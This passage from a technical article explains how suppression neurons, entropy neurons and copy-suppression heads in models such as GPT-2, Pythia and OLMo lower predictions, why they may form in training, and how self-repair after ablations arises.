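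direct effect on the logits = activation × (W_U · w_out)

W_U · w_out gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and researchers can calculate it without running the model. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can be large and positive but never falls below about −0.17, so a strong direct effect on a token has the same sign as that token's number. Like direct logit attribution, these numbers leave out any effect through later layers.

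### Reading suppression from the weights

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared the Stanford GPT-2 models, which were trained from different random initializations. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, but almost all of these matched neurons in the later layers had one of three patterns in W_U · w_out. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

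High kurtosis and negative skew together identify the suppression neurons. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest, and skew is negative when those extreme values are low. The table shows three made-up neurons in a model with a five-token vocabulary.

| Effect per unit of activation | Suppression neuron | Prediction neuron | Partition neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1970" | −0.8 | +0.8 | −1 |
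| "river" | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| "green" | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| "the" | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| "war" | +0.2 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Skew | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 |

Skew is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. For the suppression neuron, skew is −0.096 / 0.064 = −1.5. Kurtosis uses fourth powers, which remove the sign, so it is the same for the suppression and prediction neurons. With an activation of 5, the suppression neuron lowers "1970" by 4 and raises every other token by 1, so "1970" falls by 5 relative to the other tokens.

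Five values can't have a kurtosis above 3.25, but the kurtosis over a real vocabulary can be much higher. A neuron that lowered 100 of 50,000 tokens equally and left the rest alone would have a kurtosis of about 500, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics from cosine similarities, which ignore the length of the vectors. The statistics therefore show which tokens a neuron would lower, but not by how much or how often. A neuron could pass the test and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

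### Why do year neurons fire before years?

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years fires more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970", although one might expect the opposite.

They suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose a year comes next at 10 of 1,000 positions, and earlier layers favour a year at 20 positions, including those 10. A neuron that fires at those 20 positions will fire every time a year follows and only about 1% of the time otherwise. But no year follows at half the positions where it fires, and there it corrects the earlier layers' mistake by pushing year tokens down.

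The same models also have many prediction neurons for years. Gurnee and colleagues therefore propose that the prediction and suppression neurons form an ensemble, in which each neuron gives a noisy estimate of whether a year comes next and their sum is more reliable than any single estimate. If prediction neurons add 3 to the logits of years and suppression neurons subtract 1, the logits rise by only 2, and the model predicts a year less confidently than it would with the prediction neurons alone.

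Gurnee and colleagues observed the firing pattern by running the models on text, but the idea that the neurons act as an ensemble is an interpretation. They didn't ablate the suppression neurons to check whether predictions of years became less accurate or too confident.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, offer some indirect support. They selected 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons and trained simple classifiers to predict from their activations whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better than any single one. A suppression neuron's activity is evidently a good sign that its target is coming. But the researchers trained the classifiers to combine the neurons, so the result doesn't show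 that the model combines them the same way.

### Erasing the current word

Neurons that push tokens down also occur much earlier in the network, where they probably do something else. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examines Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and identifies token detectors in the first half of the network. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to at most five tokens, fired at least 95% of the time when one of them was the current token, and fired on almost nothing else. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons, and each usually detects variants of a single word.

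One neuron in layer 10 of that model detects "school", "School", "schools" and similar tokens. Its output points towards "girl", "boy" and "district", which could plausibly follow, and away from forms of "school". Over 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them, compared with about half if the vectors were random.

At the word "school", the residual stream starts as an encoding of "school", and by the last layer it must encode a prediction of the next word. A token detector seems to remove some of the original encoding. It fires at every "school", even if no part of the model predicts another "school" next. A suppression neuron for years, by contrast, fires in contexts where a year might come next, whether or not the current word is a year.

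Projecting a neuron's output onto the vocabulary doesn't show whether the neuron lowers a prediction or erases the current word's embedding, because in both cases the output points away from certain tokens. The two functions may also overlap. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so whatever remains of the current word's embedding may directly favour repeating that word. Erasing it would then also lower an unwanted prediction.

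Voita and colleagues identified the detectors from their activations and the erasure from their output weights, but did not ablate any neurons. If the detectors mainly prevent repetition, ablating them should make the model repeat the current word more. If they free up space in the residual stream, ablating them might worsen other predictions. One hint comes from GPT-2 Small, where McDougall and colleagues deleted the raw embedding after the first MLP layer without increasing the loss.

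Gurnee and colleagues found another possible kind of erasing neuron in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M. Almost all the neurons that fire most often have nearly opposite input and output weights, so they write against the direction that activates them. Most are in the first quarter of the network. They fire constantly, whereas token detectors fire on only a few tokens. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't fully understand this result.

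### What are suppression neurons doing in the last layers?

In the five GPT-2 Medium models that Gurnee and colleagues compared, prediction neurons become common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them near the very end. Five Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters show much the same pattern, so it isn't a side effect of GPT-2's shared matrix.

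Lad and colleagues repeated the count in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons are most common in the final layers of every model. The Phi models have the most suppression neurons, at nearly 25% of a layer.

Lad and colleagues call this last stage "residual sharpening". They suggest that the suppression neurons there may delete features that earlier layers used but the final prediction doesn't require, lower the logits of invalid tokens, or calibrate the model's confidence.

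The last two can have opposite effects. In the earlier "love" and "war" example, lowering the logit of "war" by 1 sharpens the prediction, raising the probability of "love" from 73% to 88%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 1 flattens the prediction to 50% each. A neuron that suppresses years could do either, sharpening the prediction when a year is the second most likely token and flattening it when a year is the most likely.

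If the last layers mainly sharpen the model's prediction, entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, should fall. Using the logit lens, Lad and colleagues found that entropy sometimes rises in the final layers of some models, including Pythia. This suggests that those layers partly reduce overconfidence. But the measurement includes the effects of everything in those layers, not only the suppression neurons.

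The study's ablations have the same limitation, because they remove or swap whole layers and so don't isolate what suppression neurons do. Swapping the last two layers made Pythia's predictions very uncertain but left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged. The claim about where suppression neurons are is therefore based only on the weights.

More recent studies have measured the effects of whole MLP layers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with several correct answers, which the model gives one after another. From layer 28, both attention and MLP outputs lower the logits of answers already given. An MLP layer can't read from earlier positions, so the researchers suggest it uses a signal that attention has brought forward. But in the very last layers, both attention and MLPs raise the logits of the correct answers again, especially those not yet given.

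*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the expectation that one or more MLP layers between 28 and 35 lower the right answer's probability on a task about time preferences. Patching each layer's MLP output separately at the last token revealed no single layer with a large enough effect. This is evidence against one dominant layer, but it provides little information about individual neurons, because suppression spread over many neurons in several layers could produce the same result.

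### Newer models complicate the sign

The weight test assumes that a strongly active neuron always has a positive activation. This doesn't hold for many recent models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU version, its activation is:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the rescaled residual stream, and Swish is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore suppress a set of tokens in one context and promote them in another.

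*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives an example from OLMo-7B. The output weights of neuron 31.9634 point away from "again", so positive activations lower that token's logit. The largest positive activations often occur where the actual next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". After a word such as "once", where "again" is plausible, the neuron's activation is weakly negative, which raises the logit of "again".

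One study separated suppression from prediction neurons in OLMo-7B by guessing each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two sets of input weights. This gave 410 suppression neurons and 1,319 prediction neurons out of 352,256, mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. The location is probably more reliable than the split, because the study itself says the guess isn't very trustworthy. For example, the rule classes neuron 31.9634 as a prediction neuron, although its strongest activations suppress "again". The totals also depend on the kurtosis threshold, which was above 230 in this study. Gurnee and colleagues examined skew among neurons with a kurtosis above 10, so the counts from different studies aren't comparable.

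Gerstner and Schütze mainly studied how a neuron's input weights relate to its output weights. They call a neuron that writes against the direction it detects a "depletion neuron". In all 12 gated models they examined, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers reinforces what it detects, while neurons in the last layers tend towards depletion. In GPT-2, the neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in the early layers, so findings about where erasure happens in GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

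Depletion fits the idea that the last layers delete features, but it isn't the same as suppressing tokens, since the deleted direction doesn't have to correspond to any word. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by their weights, give examples of when a few chosen neurons fire, and leave ablation to future work.

### Entropy neurons lower confidence without a target

Entropy neurons change the model's confidence without favouring or opposing any particular token. They work through LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which subtracts the residual stream's mean and divides the result by its standard deviation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that in GPT-2 Small these neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output therefore barely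 changes the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number.

If an entropy neuron doubles the standard deviation, it halves the gap between every pair of logits. "Love" and "war" end up 0.5 apart instead of 1, so "love" drops from 73% to 62% but is still more likely than "war".

There is good ablation evidence here. Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with LayerNorm's divisor recomputed and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases holding the divisor fixed removed most of the effect. Direct logit attribution usually holds the divisor fixed, so it would miss these neurons almost entirely.

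Neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, for example, lowers the model's confidence on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the model very confident the second time through. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the model became even more confident. The neuron's activation dropped when they disabled induction head 5.1, and dropped further when they also disabled 5.5 and 6.9. The neuron shrinks the gaps between all the logits at once, unlike an anti-induction head, which would respond to the same repetition by lowering the logit of one token.

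Some entropy neurons make the model more confident. Stopping neuron 11.584 or 11.2123 in the same way slightly raised entropy, so both had been lowering it.

Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which act on tokens according to how common they are. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, across the whole vocabulary instead of a small related set. Ablating these neurons had a much smaller effect on the loss when the frequency-related part of the logits was kept unchanged, which is evidence that they work by changing that part.

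Later work supports the LayerNorm mechanism. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating any of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium raises the loss. When the researchers replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation, the neurons no longer had an effect, and the model became overconfident. Fine-tuning may explain part of the change, because the neurons also weakened in a fine-tuned control model that kept LayerNorm.

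Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B as well as in smaller models. But these neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, even though their confidence differs.

These neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them has more effect than ablating random neurons on whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Shrinking every gap between logits by the same factor can't change which token ranks first. Some of the selected neurons may therefore also act on particular tokens, which a low average effect on the logits would not rule out.

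## Why do models learn to suppress their own predictions?

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why negative heads form, and call all three speculative. The heads might reduce overconfidence, correct crude copying by earlier layers, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current word that arises when a model uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

Researchers who experiment on a finished model can learn only what a head does now, which may not be why it formed. To learn why it formed, they need checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

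### Reducing overconfidence

The loss for a correct prediction can't fall below zero, so extra confidence eventually barely reduces it. Suppose only two words can come next and the model favours one of them. The gap between their logits grows by 2 with each row of this table.

| Gap in logits | Probability of the favoured word | Loss saved if it comes next | Loss added if it doesn't | Error rate below which the change pays |
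|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 50% to 88% | 0.57 | 1.43 | 28% |
| 2 to 4 | 88% to 98.2% | 0.11 | 1.89 | 5.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.8% |

A head that lowers the favoured word's logit reverses these changes. If it narrows the logit gap from 6 to 4, the loss rises by 0.02 when the favoured word comes next and falls by 1.98 when the other word does.

If negative heads form for this reason, the wrong words they suppress should already have very high probabilities while the heads are forming. McDougall and colleagues propose checking this in training checkpoints. Their own evidence comes from the fully trained GPT-2 Small, where they compared the output's entropy with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower entropy, but head 10.7 raises it and stands out the most. Heads 11.10 and 8.10 have smaller but noticeable effects.

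A prediction can be spread out and still be badly calibrated, so they also measured calibration. In a well-calibrated model, words that get a probability of 80% come next 80% of the time. Their overconfidence score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always completely certain. Head 10.7 again stands out, but their two descriptions of the result conflict. They write in the figure's caption that the head decreases overconfidence, but in the text they write that removing its direct effect pushes the model "from net overconfident to net under-confident". If the head decreases overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident.

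The caption is probably right. Removing the head's contribution lowers entropy, so the model becomes more confident on average. Its accuracy would have to rise by even more for it to become underconfident at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the higher loss when the head's direct path is ablated. The sentence in the text probably swaps the two states. If so, the intact GPT-2 Small is slightly underconfident overall, and head 10.7 keeps it from being overconfident.

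Even with the sign settled, the calibration result is weak evidence for this theory. Copy suppression lowers words that the model already predicts, so it would tend to flatten the output regardless of why the model learned it. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration may be incidental. The theory also doesn't explain why a model needs a separate head for this, since training could reduce confidence by weakening the copying heads.

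Suppression can make a model more confident. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes a toy example, a one-layer model with two heads trained to sort lists of numbers. On some datasets, one head copied numbers from the list and the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. When the suppressing head's output was replaced with its average, accuracy stayed the same, but loss rose slightly and entropy also rose, so the head had been making the model more confident. This is possible because lowering several logits sharpens a prediction if the wrong answers fall further than the right one.

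The researchers suggest that suppression calibrates copying in both directions, lowering confidence where the model is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raising it where the model is nearly always right, as in the toy sorting model. That would reconcile the two results, but sorting is very different from predicting text, and the toy model's suppressing head can't receive the copying head's output.

### Correcting crude copying

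Words that have appeared once in a text often appear again, which McDougall and colleagues call the "update property". Early heads might learn to copy such words largely regardless of context, and negative heads might then form to correct mistakes such as completing "All's fair in love and" with "love".

This theory fits head 10.7's behaviour after training better than a general theory of overconfidence does. A head that existed to reduce confidence should suppress any strongly predicted word, whether or not the word is in the prompt, but head 10.7 needs an earlier copy of the word to attend to.

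*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives an example where the two theories predict different targets. The prompts name a country, and the right answer is a different word. The researchers replaced the outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 with averages that carried no information about which country the prompt named. Suppression of the country's name weakened in layer 10 but stayed strong in layer 11, and the probability of the right answer rose only slightly. They concluded that the two heads mainly suppress the country's name and don't appear to suppress the answer directly. Something else must lower the answer's probability in the final layer.

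The country is already in the prompt, so crude copying would favour it. The answer's probability stayed low throughout, but its logit could still have changed considerably. The result is therefore better evidence that the heads suppress the country than that they have no effect on the answer.

Head 10.7 tends not to suppress function words, but this doesn't help to choose between the three theories. McDougall and colleagues find the pattern compatible with all of them, because the model is probably less confident about these words, gains little by copying them and is less likely to repeat them immediately.

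### Cancelling a word's prediction of itself

The third theory applies only to models that, like GPT-2, use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Because the matrix is shared, whatever remains of the current word's embedding makes the model more likely to repeat that word.

In the earlier toy example, "love" has the vector (1, 0.5) and "war" has (−0.4, 0.6). The embedding of "love" therefore adds 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 to its own logit and −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 to the logit of "war". Every word's embedding would raise that word's own logit in this way, although English rarely repeats a word immediately. A head could correct this by attending to the current word and lowering its logit.

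If negative heads formed for this purpose, they should attend mostly to the current word early in training. McDougall and colleagues suggest looking for this in checkpoints of models with a shared matrix. In the fully trained GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 responds much more strongly to a predicted word than to the current one, but it could have attended differently earlier in training.

The main objection to the shared-matrix explanation is that copy suppression also occurs, though more weakly, in Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Sharing one matrix might therefore strengthen these heads without being the reason they form.

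### Copying comes first

*Copying Before Suppression* tracks copying and suppression through training in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three go through a period when they usually give "John" a higher probability than "Mary" on the Mary-and-John sentences. Accuracy falls to about a third, below the 50% expected from choosing between the names at random, before it recovers. Over the same period, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling.

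To find the cause, the researchers took the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and looked for heads whose output made the prediction worse. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name moved each model's preference back towards "Mary". This confirmed that the heads made the prediction worse, but it didn't show that they were copying "John".

A second experiment tested directly for copying. The researchers replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John", using vectors from a sentence that had a different name in that position, and left the second "John" unchanged. The heads then favoured the substituted name. They would have kept favouring "John" if they simply favoured whichever name occurred twice.

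| Model | Lowest accuracy | Copying heads | Change in the logit of "John" | Change in the substituted name's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

The researchers also traced the main suppressing head of each finished model back through training. These heads were 8.9, 12.12 and 11.0, from the smallest model to the largest. All three were almost inactive at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. Head 8.9 changed within the next 1,000 steps.

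| Training step (Pythia-160M) | Attention of head 8.9 to the second "John" | Projection on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.9% | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end of training) | 93.4% | −6.220 |

The finished heads directly lower the logit of "John", although they may also steer later heads, as S-inhibition heads do. Copying only the finished head's weights into the low-accuracy checkpoint made each model prefer "Mary" on average. This closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and finished models at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M and 410M models below chance, so the heads had to learn a new computation during recovery rather than strengthen the early one.

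This order fits the theory that suppression corrects crude copying. McDougall and colleagues proposed testing that theory by checking whether negative heads form at the same time as copying, and in these models suppression develops somewhat later. The same order appears in two Stanford GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, both models already preferred the wrong name, but replacing the head that later became a suppression head changed the logit difference by only about −0.002 in each. These models use a shared matrix, but the result is weak evidence about whether their heads first formed to cancel self-prediction, because doing so at the final "to" would lower the logit of "to" and leave the difference between the two names unchanged.

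Overconfidence looks like a poor explanation for the Pythia heads. When its accuracy was lowest, Pythia-160M gave "John" an average probability of only 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for "Mary", and its top prediction was neither name in almost 99% of prompts. These probabilities are far below the range where extra confidence stops helping. But the model was trained on ordinary text, where it might have predicted "John" much more confidently.

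Copying develops before suppression, but the order alone doesn't show that copying caused suppression. The researchers acknowledge that they can't explain the order. Suppression may become useful only once the model can copy the repeated name, or the order may come from the training data. To find out which, researchers would have to change how copying develops and see whether suppression changes too. There is also no direct evidence that the Pythia heads respond to a prediction of "John", as copy suppression requires.

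In the list-sorting model, suppression also developed last, but apparently for another reason. Both heads first copied numbers, then divided the number range between them. One head's share shrank until that head switched to making small corrections across the whole range. The researchers think weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushed the weaker head into this role because the lists were too simple to need two copying heads. The suppressing head persisted through further training on lists with more varied gaps, although a model trained on such lists from the start develops two copying heads.

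### What fine-tuning does to negative heads

Fine-tuning on the Mary-and-John task offers a partial test of hedging. "Mary" is always right in these sentences, so a head that lowers that name's logit to hedge against error is no longer needed. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small on 6,360 such sentences. The average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and to 26.8 after 100. Even in the longest runs, the negative name movers lowered the logit of "Mary" more strongly than before.

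The heads' survival is consistent with the hedging theory. In the two-word example, a gap of 11.6 leaves a loss of only about 0.00001, so removing the heads would barely improve the loss. Their increase in strength is harder to explain as hedging. Chhabra and colleagues take it as a hint that the heads matter to the task in some less obvious way.

Copy suppression suggests a simpler explanation for the increase in the negative heads' output. Fine-tuning made the name movers promote "Mary" more strongly, which gave the negative heads a stronger prediction to suppress. Their output could grow even if their own weights hardly changed. Restoring the original weights of heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the fine-tuned model would show how much of the increase comes from changes to those weights.

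In one of two further experiments with deliberately wrong answers, every sentence ended with the repeated name, as in "John gave a drink to John". After five passes, the average logit difference had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "John", and the negative heads had switched to lowering it. Copy suppression predicts this switch, because the negative heads should lower whichever name the name movers promote.

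In the other fine-tuning dataset, the last word was a random name that didn't appear in the sentence, so copying either name was always wrong. After fine-tuning, the name movers could no longer copy "Mary", and the negative heads' suppression weakened too, so fine-tuning doesn't always strengthen negative heads when copying causes errors. Chhabra and colleagues traced the name movers' failure to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered attention away from both names. With the copying removed, the negative heads had little to suppress. Copying is often right in ordinary text, which may be why the original training kept the copying heads and added others to correct them.

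## How do suppressing heads react when other heads are removed?

Fine-tuning that stopped GPT-2 Small's name movers from copying also left its negative heads with little to suppress. Ablating the name movers can have the same effect on the negative heads within a single run. Wang and colleagues were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5% when they mean-ablated all three name movers at once.

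Wang and colleagues repeated the path-patching experiment on the ablated model to see what had compensated for the loss. The negative name movers now reduced the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even increased it. Several heads that had contributed little before the ablation became the main contributors. They named eight of these heads the backup name movers, choosing ones with no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%.

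Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and head 11.2 favours "John". The paper gives conflicting accounts of the eighth, head 9.7, which attends to the second "John". According to the main text, it copies the name, but according to the appendix, it writes against the name. If the appendix is right, this "backup" head is a suppressor.

Self-repair is any change in later components' output that offsets an ablation. Weaker suppression and stronger copying both count because they raise the logit difference, though through different mechanisms.

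### Why weaker suppression looks like repair

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, so the net effect is 0.3x. If the early component's output is set to zero, the later one subtracts nothing. The logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, so it looks as though 70% of the loss was repaired, even though no other component has taken over the early one's role.

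They call this "anti-erasure". It requires a causal link from the early component to the later one. If a third component drove both, the later one would still subtract after the early one was removed.

McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the later component subtracts exactly x. Removing the early component then changes nothing, as would also happen with a perfect backup. But with erasure the two components' combined contribution is zero before and after the ablation, whereas a perfect backup keeps it at x.

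Without the name movers' signal, the negative heads in GPT-2 Small lose nearly all of their extra attention to "Mary" over the first "John", so they lower the logit for "Mary" less. When McDougall and colleagues replaced that signal, the extra attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

It is less clear why head 10.7 helps the model after the knockout. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to can increase the logit difference only by lowering "John" more than "Mary". A small difference would be enough, but Wang and colleagues did not identify the mechanism.

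### How much of the repair comes from the negative heads?

McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the name movers were ablated (x_c) and afterwards (y_c). They defined head c's share of the self-repair as:

share = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

The sum covers all the later heads. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Head | Before | After | Change | Share |
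|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | 50% |
| Backup | +0.2 | +2.2 | +2.0 | 67% |
| Another head | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −17% |

The suppressor gets credit for half the repair even though it still lowers the logit of "Mary".

By this measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair on the Mary-and-John sentences. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of that to copy suppression, because the name movers control where the two heads attend.

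The 39% is a share of the net change across attention heads, so it leaves out MLPs and the rescaling before the logits. The researchers also may not have ablated all three name movers, because the text refers to all three but the figure's caption mentions only those in layer 9. Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.7 and can't affect it, so including 10.0 could change the shares.

### Backup heads respond in the opposite way

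The name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less to it. McDougall and colleagues found this in the weights by combining a name mover's OV matrix with a later head's QK matrix for 141 names. For each name, they ranked how strongly the later head would attend to it, compared with the other names, after the name mover had copied it. A median rank near 1 means the later head attends to the copied name more than to most others, and a rank near 141 means it attends to it less.

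| Head type | When name movers copy "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Suppresses less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Copies more |

The prediction of "Mary" doesn't seem to steer the backup heads away from attending to that name. McDougall and colleagues removed the component along the unembedding vector of "Mary" from the relevant heads' output before it reached the backup heads' queries. This hardly changed the contribution of most backup heads. Adding more of that component from name mover 9.9, which increases the negative heads' attention to "Mary", didn't consistently reduce the backup heads' attention to the name.

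The backup heads must be responding to something else in the name movers' output. Rushing and Nanda suggest it might be a signal that a name has already been copied, so that later heads don't copy it again. They also saw backup heads copying names in more general text, so the label "backup" partly reflects the task being studied. The heads also began copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This is consistent with such a signal, but the intervention also skipped everything else computed between the two inputs, so it can't isolate the signal's effect.

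*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one backup name mover's direct contribution to the logit difference in GPT-2 Small rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when the primary name movers were removed, while that of a random comparison head stayed near zero. The backup head already attended strongly to the right name in the intact model, so it wasn't completely inactive. Its attention may still have been weaker than it would have been without the name movers.

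### How head 10.7 affects head 11.10

Negative head 10.7 also affects the other negative head, 11.10, which is one layer later and receives input that already includes 10.7's suppression. If 10.7 has lowered the prediction of "Mary", 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating 10.7 leaves that prediction stronger, so 11.10 should suppress it more and offset some of the change.

McDougall and colleagues tested the connection between heads 10.7 and 11.10 on OpenWebText. They kept 10.7's direct effect on the logits but mean-ablated its effect on later components. Head 11.10 then received input without 10.7's suppression, although that suppression still reached the output. The researchers expected the two heads together to lower the same token's logit too far.

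Ablating all of head 10.7's indirect paths raised the average loss about twice as much as ablating all of them except the path to head 11.10. That path therefore explains up to half of 10.7's indirect benefit, but this benefit is small because most of 10.7's effect on the loss runs through its direct path to the logits. The researchers were surprised that keeping the path to 11.10 made little difference to the KL divergence. The path therefore seems to explain little of the overall change in the model's predictions.

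Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found more evidence of the connection by weakening the name movers gradually instead of ablating them. They moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 between their normal values and their values on a paired sentence with a different answer. They called the position on this scale the dose, λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the other sentence's value. For seven of the ten later heads tested, a straight line described the response:

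contribution = own + γ · λ

"Own" is the head's contribution at the midpoint. If γ is negative, the head's contribution rises as the name movers' normal signal weakens. All seven heads had a negative γ, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope.

Head 11.10's response was curved, and a linear fit explained only 41% of the variance. When the researchers also controlled 10.7's output, in the same way as the name movers' output, a linear fit explained 97%, and γ changed from −0.07 to −0.27. They conclude that 11.10 receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7, which had been absorbing most of 11.10's response.

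The change was specific to head 11.10, since no other head's slope changed by more than about a quarter. However, the curve may depend partly on the set-up, because all ten heads passed the test for a linear response under a different convention for the reference values.

### Why the effects of single ablations do not add up

A toy example shows how this dependence affects measurements. A copier adds 3 to the logit of "Mary". Suppressor A removes 40% of the current value, and suppressor B then removes 30% of what remains. In the intact chain, A reduces the value from 3.00 to 1.80, and B reduces it to 1.26.

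| Component removed | A writes | B writes | Final value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | −0.54 | 1.26 | – |
| A | – | −0.90 | 2.10 | +0.84 |
| B | −1.20 | – | 1.80 | +0.54 |
| A and B | – | – | 3.00 | +1.74 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.26 |

Removing A raises the final value by 0.84, and removing B raises it by 0.54. These add up to 1.38, but removing both raises it by 1.74. The 0.36 difference arises because B suppresses more when A is absent, writing −0.90 instead of −0.54.

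A's effect therefore depends on whether B is present. Removing A raises the output by 0.84 when B is present and by 1.20 when B has already been removed. Direct logit attribution gives −1.20 for A in the intact chain, so it would overestimate how much the output rises when only A is removed.

The last row of the table shows apparent repair without any backup. The copier contributed 3, but removing it lowers the output by only 1.26. The other 1.74 comes from the two suppressors, which no longer have anything to suppress. The self-repair formula attributes 69% of the repair to A and 31% to B.

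Real heads don't remove a fixed percentage, and their output doesn't simply shrink to zero, since head 10.7 changes sign after the knockout. But whenever one suppressor's output depends on another's, the effects of removing each alone generally won't add up to the effect of removing both.

### Erasing MLPs and neurons

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in MLP layers. They ablated single layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the later layers' direct effects on the top token changed. Several late MLP layers normally lowered that token's logit, but they lowered it less when the researchers ablated an attention layer that promoted the token.

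In some cases, a later attention layer also increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Later attention accounted for more of the response when they ablated early layers, but when they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs suppressing less. For ablations at the middle layers where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

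Dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, because DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without it and the model still shows self-repair. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup behaviour came from training with dropout.

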